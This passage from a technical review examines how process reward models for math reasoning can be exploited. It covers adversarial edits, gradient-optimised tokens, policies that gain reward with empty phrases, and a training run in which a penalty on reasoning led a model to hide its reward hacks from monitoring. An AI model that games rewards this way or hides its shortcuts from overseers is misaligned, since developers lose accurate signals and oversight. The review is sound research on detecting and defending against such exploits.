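where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_\eta$ are the standard deviations of the scores and of the error. The covariance with correctness stays the same, but the scores spread out more, which dilutes it. To bring Math-Shepherd from 0.381 down to 0.229, the error would need about 1.8 times the variance of the scores themselves.

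Their own plot of Math-Shepherd's scores doesn't fit this explanation, though they present it as a match. Reordering raised the scores of wrong solutions and left those of right solutions roughly unchanged. The error is therefore related to correctness, which the theorem rules out. For a policy in training, this would be worse than noise, because the policy could learn to order the steps of a wrong solution in a way that raises its score. Two of the three reordering strategies also used the PRM's own scores, moving the highest-scoring step as early or as late as the dependencies allowed, so the edits weren't entirely independent of the PRM.

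Reordering also made some solutions invalid, which can happen when a step uses a quantity before it is defined. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. The researchers removed the invalid solutions they found, but people checked only that sample, so perhaps a tenth of the remaining reordered solutions are invalid too. A PRM should score these solutions lower, but doing so reduces its correlation because the final answer is still right. Part of Math-Shepherd's 0.152 may therefore reflect correct scoring.

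### Rewording and broken logic

Tiwari and colleagues test sensitivity as well as invariance. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark with human-marked errors, and checked by hand the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5. They used the last step's score as the solution's score for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, and the lowest step score for Qwen's.

Four kinds of edit kept the meaning: rephrasing, longer wording, shorter wording, and a different order within a single step. These edits changed both PRMs' scores by an average of −0.01 to −0.04. This is consistent with the finding that Skywork's scores are sensitive to order, because Shihab and colleagues moved whole steps.

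It does seem to contradict *CoLD*, in which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs score a step higher when it is longer, even if the content is the same. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them wordily. The two groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues looked at the scores of individual steps, and raising one step's score doesn't change a solution's minimum score unless that step had the lowest score.

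Zheng and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by subtracting a penalty proportional to length and training a second network to estimate how much of a score comes from wordiness. When they used the corrected PRM to choose among 16 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 tokens and accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%. With two weaker policies, accuracy rose only about one point. The length penalty alone barely improved accuracy, so the bias is apparently more than a preference for extra tokens.

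Tiwari and colleagues' other four edits made the solution wrong or unsupported, which should lower the score a lot. Their appendix table gives the average score changes.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
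| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The table's row for unrelated questions conflicts with the paper's main text. According to the text and its figure, Skywork's score usually dropped by about 0.8 when the question changed, while Qwen's hardly moved. In the table, Qwen's PRM reacts more strongly than Skywork's. The results for false assumptions also conflict. Qwen's PRM misses them according to one figure caption, but penalises them heavily in the table. It is therefore unclear which PRM fails on which edit. The table's standard deviations, mostly between 0.25 and 0.35, still support the broader finding that detection is uneven, with some corrupted solutions losing nearly all of their score and others very little.

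Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. If the table is right, this conclusion is too strong for Qwen's PRM. Changing the numbers in the question lowered its score by 0.85 on average, even though the solution was just as fluent.

### Turning right answers into wrong ones

An edit that leaves a right answer right does no harm by itself, and an edit that ruins an answer and lowers its score is one the PRM has caught. The dangerous kind ruins the answer and raises the score. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, search for exactly these. For a solution $x$ and an edit $\tau$, they define the exploit gain as

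$$\ell = \mathbf{1}\{x \text{ is right and } \tau(x) \text{ is wrong}\}\cdot\max\big(0,\ S(\tau(x))-S(x)\big)$$

An edit that changes the answer to a wrong one and raises the score from 0.70 to 0.85 has a gain of 0.15, while an edit that raises the score but leaves the answer correct has a gain of zero.

Shihab and Afrin use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible edits into cells and keeps the best one found in each. A search for the single highest gain would tend to return many versions of one trick. Their grid has 25 cells, for five kinds of edit at five strengths. The kinds include fake verification steps, authoritative mathematical language and repetition of the wrong answer. The algorithm picks a stored edit, changes its kind or strength, and keeps the new version if it beats the current best in its cell. It makes 45 attempts for each solution.

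On 107 GSM8K solutions, the search found 44 successful edits against Qwen's PRM when a solution's score was the mean of its step scores, with a largest gain of 0.294, and one when it was the minimum. On 82 MATH-500 solutions, it found 41 under the mean and 19 under the minimum, with largest gains of 0.232 and 0.020. On these harder problems, using the minimum mainly made the exploits smaller and did less to reduce their number.

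The counts cover attempts, and one solution can account for several. Under the mean, the search found an exploit for 16.8% of the GSM8K solutions, but only 3.7% had one that gained more than 0.1. For the RLHFlow model, more than 600 edits succeeded under each rule, but none gained more than 0.005. Shihab and Afrin also tried a Skywork PRM, but they excluded the run because their software misread the model's output and returned zero for every score, which would have looked like perfect robustness.

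Most of the successful edits put fluent checking steps after a wrong answer. A control experiment tested whether the persuasive language mattered by using five plainer edits, each of which also added 2 to the final number. The two that padded the solution with empty filler or a restatement of the goal produced all 47 successes. The other three, which changed an intermediate number, dropped a step or swapped two operands, produced none. So padding can work without arguing for the wrong answer, as long as it scores far enough above the solution's average to offset any drop in score from that answer.

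### What testing most of the attacks can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing the exploits in most cells of an archive does not guarantee that the worst remaining exploit is much smaller. Suppose an archive has 25 cells, the worst gain in every cell is 0.3, and developers bring 24 of them to zero. The average across cells falls from 0.3 to 0.012, but the worst gain is still 0.3, and an optimiser can reach it through the one unrepaired cell. The fraction of repaired cells limits the average gain and the number of bad cells that can remain, but not the worst gain.

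One illustration uses an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst is 1. Repairing either 55% or 82% of the cells left a worst severity of 0.954. Repairing 96% left it at 0.616, and repairing all but one cell left it at 0.149.

A limit on the worst case requires some assurance that similar attacks have similar gains. Suppose that every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of one the developer has tested, that the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$ after the repair. Then

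$$\text{worst gain} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

because any attack can differ from its nearest tested neighbour by at most $L r$.

Shihab and Afrin used figures from their own search, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 0.46$. If the tested cells leave out a whole kind of edit, $r$ is 1 and the limit is 0.48, above the 0.294 they had found without any repair. Testing 20 cells gave the same limit as testing five. Testing all 25 lowered it to 0.02, but they don't treat even that as a guarantee, because $L$ is only the largest value they observed. The distance also compares cells and ignores the text, so two very different edits in the same cell count as identical. The grid doesn't cover new kinds of edit.

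### Letting gradients choose the tokens

Tiwari and colleagues search much more freely, using the PRM's gradients to choose up to 100 tokens that raise the score of any flawed solution. They start with a probability for every vocabulary token at each position, then adjust these probabilities to increase the average score, with a growing penalty that forces the probabilities at each position towards a single token. They optimised the tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, and tested them on eight from AIME 2025.

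| PRM | Score on the 2025 solutions | With 100 optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The tokens for the smallest PRM were mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting marks. An effect that large on unseen problems is probably real even with eight solutions, but the small rise for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model could easily be chance. The setup also favors the attacker, who controls the text just before the only score that counts, because Tiwari and colleagues put the tokens at the end and use Skywork's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution.

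For Qwen's PRM, Tiwari and colleagues inserted the tokens before the solution, because text after the first error cannot raise the minimum step score. Even on the eight solutions used for the optimisation, the score ended at 0.437, compared with 0.658 without added tokens. They attribute this resistance to the use of the minimum, and they may be right. But the optimiser lowered the score it was meant to raise, so a stronger one might have succeeded.

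### Training a policy on the scores

To see whether an ordinary policy would find such weaknesses, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. Against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. Against Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Cheng's policies used the same exploit when they answered "Thank you."

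The Skywork run needs more explanation, because its solutions still looked like mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematical content. If the policy had gained reward through better reasoning, the rephrased solutions should have scored about the same. The untrained policy's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

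$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

In the earlier test of Skywork's larger PRM, rewording lowered ordinary solutions' scores by only about 0.02, so a drop of 0.169 suggests that the policy had learned particular phrasings that the PRM favoured. Accuracy hardly moved, which means nearly all of the extra reward was undeserved. An estimated 43% of it depended on wording. The other 57% survived rewording, but so would a gain from more elaborate structure, so it is not evidence of better reasoning.

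The flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the PRMs than the rising reward. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3 to 4% is about one of them, and even training with an exact answer check might have improved such a weak policy very little. The experiment included no such run, so it cannot show how much the PRMs' flaws lowered accuracy. But both PRMs gave high rewards to useless solutions, which the policy found without help from gradients or hand-written edits.

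Quick tests before training might predict such results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) trained policies to explain access-control decisions, where a program can work out exactly which reasons matter. When the checker was deliberately lenient and overlooked unnecessary reasons, policies learned to pad their explanations. A measure of how often the checker ranked the worse of two texts higher helped predict such problems. The checkers were hand-built, so it is unclear whether the same test works for learned PRMs.

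### Catching the edits

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple ways to detect their edits on Math-Shepherd. The best one flags a solution if the lower of its PRM and critic scores is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original solution. It caught 19% of the solutions with added steps and 34% of the reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5 to 6% of honest solutions. A version that subtracts a penalty for each step caught 13% and 22%, respectively. Both methods compare against the original solution, which a developer scoring a policy's output would not have.

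The third method, conformal abstention, compares a solution's score with those of 1,000 honest solutions and abstains if the score is too unusual. It caught none of the edits. The researchers attribute this to the edited solutions' scores staying within the normal range. But their formula abstains only on unusually low scores, so it could not have caught an edit that raised the score.

### Repairing a PRM with its own failures

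Shihab and Afrin instead retrain the PRM on the exploits they find. For each pair of a right solution $x$ and its ruined version $\tau(x)$, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ S(\tau(x))-S(x)+m\big)$$

with $m = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the ruined version scores 0.85 and the right one 0.70, the quantity in the maximum is 0.25. It reaches zero once the ruined version scores at least 0.10 below the right one. The usual loss is there to stop the PRM from satisfying the penalty by simply lowering every score.

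They found exploits on 53 GSM8K problems, trained Qwen's PRM on them, and then searched for new exploits on 54 other problems. The search had succeeded on 8 of the 54 (0.148) before this training, and succeeded on 2 to 4 (0.037 to 0.074) afterwards, depending on the random seed. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so almost two thirds of it remained in the worst of the three runs. Training on ordinary examples alone changed nothing, which confirms that the improvement came from the exploits.

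The later experiment is a better guide than the more impressive results of an earlier repair, because the earlier GSM8K comparison did not match the attacks before and after the repair. In those earlier results, successful edits fell from 44 to 1 on GSM8K and from 41 to 0 on MATH-500.

The repaired PRM also became slightly better at ranking right solutions above corrupted ones. Its scores became less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both right and wrong solutions. The lower accuracy matters mainly if a policy trains on the scores.

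The repair did not require the search for varied exploits. Random edits, an exhaustive run through the grid, and the strongest exploits alone each reduced the number of vulnerable problems to 2 of 54. Shihab and Afrin accept this and claim only that the archive helps a developer track what they have tested. Their experiment cannot show whether a repair carries over to new kinds of attack, because every exploit in the training set for the main repair used fake verification steps.

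Switching from the mean to the minimum step score may be the simpler remedy for this weakness. It required no training and left one successful edit on GSM8K. However, the minimum can rank ordinary solutions less well when one step gets an undeservedly low score, and policies learned to write nothing under this rule.

### Training against an opponent that plants errors

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) alternate between training a generator to write wrong steps that a PRM accepts and training the PRM to catch them. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution, and the PRM judges whether the new step is right. The generator earns 1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if it is still right. The PRM earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Both models have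 8 billion parameters.

Adv-RM infers that an answer is bad from a second reward model's low score. Here, automatic checks compare the new step with the original, testing whether the two are algebraically equivalent, whether they give the same numbers, and whether the units and the conditions of any theorem hold. The new step counts only if it also stays close to the original in wording and is between half and twice as long.

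One of their problems shows how the errors become subtler. It involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, and asks for the chance of a 2 on the second. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but took the plain average and got 1/4. An odd first roll has a probability of only 1/3, so the right answer is

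$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac26+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac29$$

Every calculation in the wrong version is correct, and its only error is the choice of average. Half of the steps used to train the PRM are correct, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect the older, cruder mistakes.

Juneja and colleagues report that guiding four policies with the resulting PRM on five sets of mathematics problems gave accuracy 3.4 points higher than guiding them with the strongest earlier PRM. The individual results in their table support a gain of about 2.3 points. Part of the discrepancy comes from one policy, for which they list the earlier PRM's average as 72.6%, although its five scores average 79.9%. They also built a PRM version of Adv-RM, which did worse than the earlier PRM on all five sets with both policies they tried. This version used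 two PRMs that differed only in their random seeds, so the two probably shared many errors.

The new PRM also worked as a training reward. A 12-billion-parameter policy reached 86.8% on MATH-500 when trained on the sum of the PRM's step scores plus a reward for correct answers, compared with 80.0% when trained on the answer reward alone. Accuracy rose here even though summing step scores had ruined the policy in Jiaxuan Gao's experiments. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether the solutions grew longer or whether a longer run would have collapsed.

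The PRM still missed some errors, particularly theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. In one case it accepted the use of the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect their generator was too weak to produce many errors of this kind.

They judge the PRM by how well it guides policies and agrees with human step labels, but they don't attack it after training. Their generator rewrites one step at a time and keeps the length similar, so the training data never includes padding, reordered steps or an empty answer. A PRM trained this way could become much better at spotting subtle mistakes and still give a perfect score to a sentence that promises to solve the problem.

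## Does scoring every step make the reward easier to exploit?

The attack-surface claim rests on a count. As Shihab and colleagues argue, every step score is one more decision that can go wrong. Suppose a PRM misjudges each step 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it misjudges at least one step of a ten-step solution is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

An ORM with the same error rate scores each solution once and is wrong 5% of the time, so by this count the PRM is eight times as likely to make a mistake.

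However, a policy profits only from mistakes that raise the reward of a bad solution. Take a solution with three wrong steps, and let its reward be the lowest step score. It passes only if the PRM misses all three errors, and the chance of that is

$$0.05^3=0.000125$$

or 0.0125%. The ORM would pass the same solution 5% of the time, which is 400 times as often.

### Which mistakes a policy can use

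Both calculations describe the same PRM. The first applies if the reward is the sum of the step scores, and the second applies if it is the lowest step score. Using the lowest score also penalizes some correct solutions, because a correct ten-step solution has the same 40% chance that at least one good step gets a bad score.

The 0.0125% depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they probably aren't. The wrong steps in a solution come from the same policy, share a style, and often result from the same slip. In the fraction problem scored earlier, step 5 has a 7 where it should have a 14, and step 6 follows correctly from step 5. A PRM that misses the slip in step 5 will probably also accept step 6.

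Suppose 1% of wrong solutions have some feature, such as a confident tone, that makes the PRM miss every error in them. The PRM's other mistakes are still independent, and it still misses 5% of wrong steps overall. The table compares this case with the two extremes for solutions with three wrong steps. The last column better reflects optimisation, because best-of-n and training both search through many solutions.

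| Scorer | One wrong solution passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 5% | 99.4% |
| PRM, minimum, independent errors | 0.0125% | 1.2% |
| PRM, minimum, 1% of solutions fool it throughout | 1.0% | 64% |
| PRM, minimum, errors always shared | 5% | 99.4% |

A small amount of shared error removes most of the protection. Training would make this worse because the policy would learn to write more solutions that fool the PRM at every step. It could also learn to make only one mistake per solution, and the PRM would miss 5% of those mistakes even if its errors were independent.

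The table also assumes that judging a whole solution is exactly as error-prone as judging one step. This needs to be tested, since either could be more error-prone.

### What a policy gains from step scores

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives each solution a single score, so it needs no rule for combining step scores. A policy therefore cannot collect many small rewards from it, as one policy did under step-level scoring with the padded solution that earned 146 points.

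A PRM also needs a definition of a step. Many systems start a new step at each blank line, including those in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the main comparison of PRMs and ORMs. The policy writes the blank lines, so it controls how many scores it receives. Policies have put a whole solution into one step, or spread simple additions over several, depending on which earned more reward. Layout can also affect an ORM's score, as the biases towards lists and length show, but it cannot change the number of rewards.

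Step labels are also harder to get right than outcome labels. A program can check a final answer against the answer key, but a person or a model has to judge each step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on Qwen's PRM, reported that labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer from that step, generally produced worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge.

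Lee and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some of the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They varied both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label. An ordinary PRM became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while a generative PRM was less affected. An ORM trained on final answers doesn't have this problem because it never uses step labels.

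The test measured accuracy and did not involve an optimiser. Random flips may also understate the danger, because a language model that labels steps will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a PRM can learn them as rules. A policy can then exploit those rules, just as it can exploit a trick that a final-answer checker always accepts.

### What step scores can catch

Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer feedback was enough for accurate answers on grade-school problems, but sound reasoning required either step-level feedback or a learned reward model that imitates it.

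Selecting training samples with an ORM instead of a final-answer check removed more than half of the faulty reasoning behind correct answers, which weakens the case for PRMs. The experiment is stronger evidence for using learned scorers over exact checks than for using PRMs over ORMs.

Lightman and colleagues provide better evidence for step scores, because their PRM's lead over their ORM grew with the number of sampled solutions. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that a reward model might score too highly, so the lead should have shrunk if the PRM had been more prone to this error than the ORM. The lead may have grown partly because they multiplied the step probabilities, so an extra step could lower a solution's score but never raise it.

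"Let's Verify Step by Step" also reports a smaller experiment, which used a large process reward model (PRM) in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on the same solutions with different kinds of labels. Step labels worked best. Using the large PRM to give each solution a single label came second, ahead of labels from final-answer checks, presumably because the PRM rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels over final-answer checks therefore comes from better labels, and the rest comes from labelling each step.

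They also argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, while outcome supervision may reward any reasoning that produces the right result. This holds only as long as the PRM can identify endorsed reasoning in the output of a policy trained to maximise its scores. Policies have since earned near-perfect step scores for writing "Understand pattern" or promising to solve the problem, neither of which a labeller would have accepted as a solution.

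### Dense rewards in small environments

In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) varied reward density independently of the reward's alignment and complexity in five custom reinforcement learning environments. The reward was either dense or sparse, closely or loosely aligned with the true objective, and simple or complex. They ran each of the eight combinations in every environment with 15 random seeds, for a total of 600 runs. All three researchers also worked on *EST-PRM*, the source of the attack-surface claim.

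| Change in the reward | Effect on the frequency of hacking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse to dense | −18.7% | < 0.001 |
| Low to high alignment | −31.2% | < 0.001 |
| Simple to complex | +9.4% | 0.003 |
| Dense and highly aligned, extra effect | −7.6% | 0.021 |
| Dense and complex, extra effect | +5.2% | 0.089 |

Akter and colleagues found that dense rewards reduced exploitation and complex rewards increased it. They think frequent feedback guides an agent towards the intended behaviour, and they suggest that complex rewards offer more opportunities for exploitation, which is essentially the attack-surface argument.

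Replacing a success reward with a PRM makes the reward denser and more complex. If the effects add up, this changes the frequency of hacking by −18.7 + 9.4 + 5.2, or about −4%. That is close to no effect, and the 5.2 figure is not statistically significant.

These numbers are weak evidence of the size of the effect in language models, because the rewards were hand-written formulas in toy environments, with no learned scorer that a well-phrased step could mislead. It is also unclear whether the 18.7% is a relative change or one in percentage points, since the paper's table gives it as −0.187 and its text as a percentage.

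The experiment dates from a 2025 version of the work. The version published in July 2026 keeps it in an appendix and adds a warning that the environments were designed to maximise the contrast between conditions, so real deployments would probably show smaller effects. The result still shows that more frequent rewards do not necessarily lead to more hacking.

### A comparison across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues compared ORMs and PRMs built from the same base models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested an ordinary version of each, which outputs a score directly, and a generative version, which writes out its check before scoring. For mathematics, they trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. For the wider comparison, they used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health, with step labels generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama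 model.

| | Mathematics | 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | PRM better | about equal |
| Generative models | ORM slightly better | ORM clearly better |

These are best-of-n results. In mathematics, the smaller ordinary ORM did worse than a simple majority vote. The generative ORM was the best of the four across the 14 subjects, and this held for solutions from four language models.

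The ordinary pair is the fairer comparison, because both models learned from the same set of solutions. In the generative pair, the PRM had less training data than the ORM. Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdict matched the known labels, and a check for the PRM had to match every step label up to the first mistake, which is hard for a long solution. Across the 14 subjects, this left 94,156 training examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM.

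The filter also removed a disproportionate share of long solutions. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the solution lengths in each training set and those in the test set. It was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 for the ORM's data and 3.1 for the PRM's. The generative PRM did worst in the subjects where this distance was largest. Its poor results may therefore be due more to the filter than to scoring every step.

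### Longer solutions and recovered mistakes

Lee and colleagues also blame step scoring itself, arguing that errors build up as a solution gets longer. They prove that an ORM's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of the score, has an upper bound that does not depend on the solution's length, while a PRM's grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

The contrast between the ORM and the PRM is weaker than it looks. The ORM's limit doesn't depend on length because the theorem assumes that the variance of the ORM's error doesn't. That assumption is open to question, since judging a 40-step proof as a whole could well be harder than judging a four-step one. One would also expect errors to grow in proportion to length when step scores are multiplied, but the ordinary PRM in the experiments used the minimum step score.

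The measurements only partly support the theory. Both PRMs lost accuracy relative to the ORMs as solutions got longer. But across the 14 subjects, the ordinary PRM's gain over majority voting was almost uncorrelated with the average number of steps (−0.06). The same correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, whose training data lacked long solutions, and +0.32 and +0.40 for the two ORMs.

Their other explanation is that PRMs cannot account for a policy correcting its own mistake, because developers usually train them on the assumption that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. On ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but still ended in the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly on these. A larger base model improved the ORMs' results but made the PRMs' results worse.

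Whether this is a fault in the PRMs depends on what the developer wants. Lee and colleagues count a solution as good if its final answer is right, and they treat these solutions as recoveries. Some may instead be wrong reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, which Uesato and colleagues wanted a reward model to reject. Lee and colleagues' scoring penalizes a PRM for rejecting such a solution, even though the rejection is correct by Uesato and colleagues' standard.

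When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final one, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further with the larger base model. So an ORM can depend on the intermediate steps, not just the final one, even though it returns only one score.

Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary PRMs for short solutions with clean labels, and ORMs for long solutions or noisy labels. This advice is reasonable for selecting answers, but they did not attack any of the models or train a policy on them, so the experiment does not measure how easy each is to exploit.

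### Step labels outside their own subject

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that step labels helped on the tasks they covered but carried over poorly to others. They trained their reward models on about 40% general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. For the PRM, they added automatic step labels like Math-Shepherd's to the reasoning tasks and kept ordinary preference labels for chat. They recommend collecting step labels for every task that matters.

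This matters for reward hacking because a policy usually trains on many kinds of prompt at once. A PRM that scores algebra well may score a legal argument unreliably, and the policy will optimise those scores just as hard. Lee and colleagues' ordinary PRM only matched the ORM, even though they had step labels for all 14 subjects. The automatic labels may have been too noisy to give the PRM an advantage.

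In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, the optimiser may receive only one reward per solution, even from the PRM. They describe process supervision as a form of extra annotation, and cite earlier work in which a PRM's last step score gave the best results in best-of-n. If only that score counts, the PRM and ORM differ in their training labels but not in the number of rewards they give.

All of the policy training used ORMs, so it did not test whether a policy would exploit the step scores. The training runs do show why best-of-n results are a poor substitute for that test. Sampling more answers and using a larger reward model raised best-of-n results considerably, but policies trained with the same reward models improved much less. With four samples per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average on five benchmarks from 50.7% to only 52.3%. With more training data,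 the reward kept rising while benchmark scores barely changed.

### Whether outcome labels are harder to learn from

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* approaches the comparison mathematically. It treats a solution as a path of $H$ steps, each with a true reward, and an outcome label as the total of those rewards. A learner who sees only totals can look for step rewards that add up to them as closely as possible, and then use these as if somebody had labelled the steps. The paper proves that, with high probability, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

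$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data did.

If solutions become twice as long, $N$ must be eight times as large to keep the bound constant. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the exponential growth researchers had feared. Suppose the new policy makes each of ten choices twice as often as the old one. A particular ten-step path then becomes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely, while the ratio for any single step might be only 2. The new theorem needs only the single-step ratio, instead of the path ratio used in earlier analyses.

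This improvement may not apply to language models, where the situation at each step is normally everything written so far. The situation at the last step then includes the whole solution, so the two ratios are equal. Outcome labels are still no worse than step labels by this measure, but learning from either requires data that cover whole solutions.

The theorem also has little bearing on reward hacking. It assumes that the true reward is among the functions under consideration and that the data cover the new policy's behaviour. A policy that hacks its reward typically writes things that were rare or absent in the data, which makes $C$ enormous and the bound too loose to guarantee anything. The result is an argument only against paying for step labels when outcome labels would do.

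Another result in the paper, more directly relevant to exploitation, is that the advantage of a step is an optimal process reward when a checker is available or a model can finish partial solutions. The advantage is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it. Rewarding the expected result itself, which Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, can lead to worse policies.

Suppose a solution has a 90% chance of ending correctly, and the policy adds a sentence that restates the question, leaving the chance at 90%. The useless sentence gets a reward of 0.9 if the reward equals that chance, but zero if it equals the change in that chance. Rewarding the change follows the same principle as potential-based shaping, which suggests that step scores are much less dangerous when the policy is rewarded only for the improvement each step brings.

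### How closely the comparisons match

| Comparison | Base model | Training data | What used the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, smaller experiment | same | same solutions, different labels | best-of-n |
| Lee and colleagues, ordinary models | same | same solutions, different labels | best-of-n |
| Lee and colleagues, generative models | same | unequal after filtering | best-of-n |
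| Hou and colleagues | same | extra step labels for the PRM | best-of-n |
| *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* | none (theory) | same coverage assumed | any suitable offline algorithm |

The well-matched experiments all use reward models only to select among sampled solutions, not to train the policy. Because the policy stays fixed in best-of-n, it can't learn to pad its solutions or move its step boundaries, which are two of the main risks of step scores. A PRM that matches or beats an ORM in such a test could still fail badly in training.

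Training comparisons disagree. In the comparison closest to this question, by Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues, adding an ORM to the success reward changed nothing, while using a PRM with summed scores wrecked the policy. In *Math-Shepherd*, however, a policy trained with step scores was more accurate than one trained with an ORM. How the developers used the scores explains at least as much of this difference as how many scores there were.

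Comparing attack results for ORMs with those for PRMs does not show which is easier to exploit, because the tests and data differ. For example, an ORM may have failed on paraphrased answers and a PRM on padded ones. A fair test would train both kinds of model from the same base model on the same solutions, test them on the same edits with the same search budget, and then train policies against each. It would also need to try several rules for combining step scores, since a result for the sum would not hold for the minimum.

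### When a penalty hides the fault

Scoring written reasoning can also make a policy's faults harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. They cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

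According to the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the scorer no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although two small runs are limited evidence.

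The model in Google's run could avoid the penalty by leaving out the words that revealed the shortcut, and the shortcut still worked. But a PRM that really checks the mathematics should still mark down a wrong calculation, because changing the words around it does not make it right.

Step-level scoring becomes more like outcome scoring when the policy can leave out the calculation. A solution that jumps from the equation to the answer contains no wrong step for the PRM to find, although a good PRM might penalize the gap. Corrected mistakes also create an incentive to omit steps. The PRMs that Lee and colleagues tested tended to reject solutions with a wrong step even when the final answer was right. A policy trained on the lowest step score from such a PRM could therefore get a higher reward by leaving out a corrected mistake than by showing it. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Google tested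 this, but it follows directly from the reward.

A developer can reduce the risk by using the PRM to score only the finished solution, not the reasoning before it. But the scores then can't show whether the policy used the steps in that solution to find the answer.
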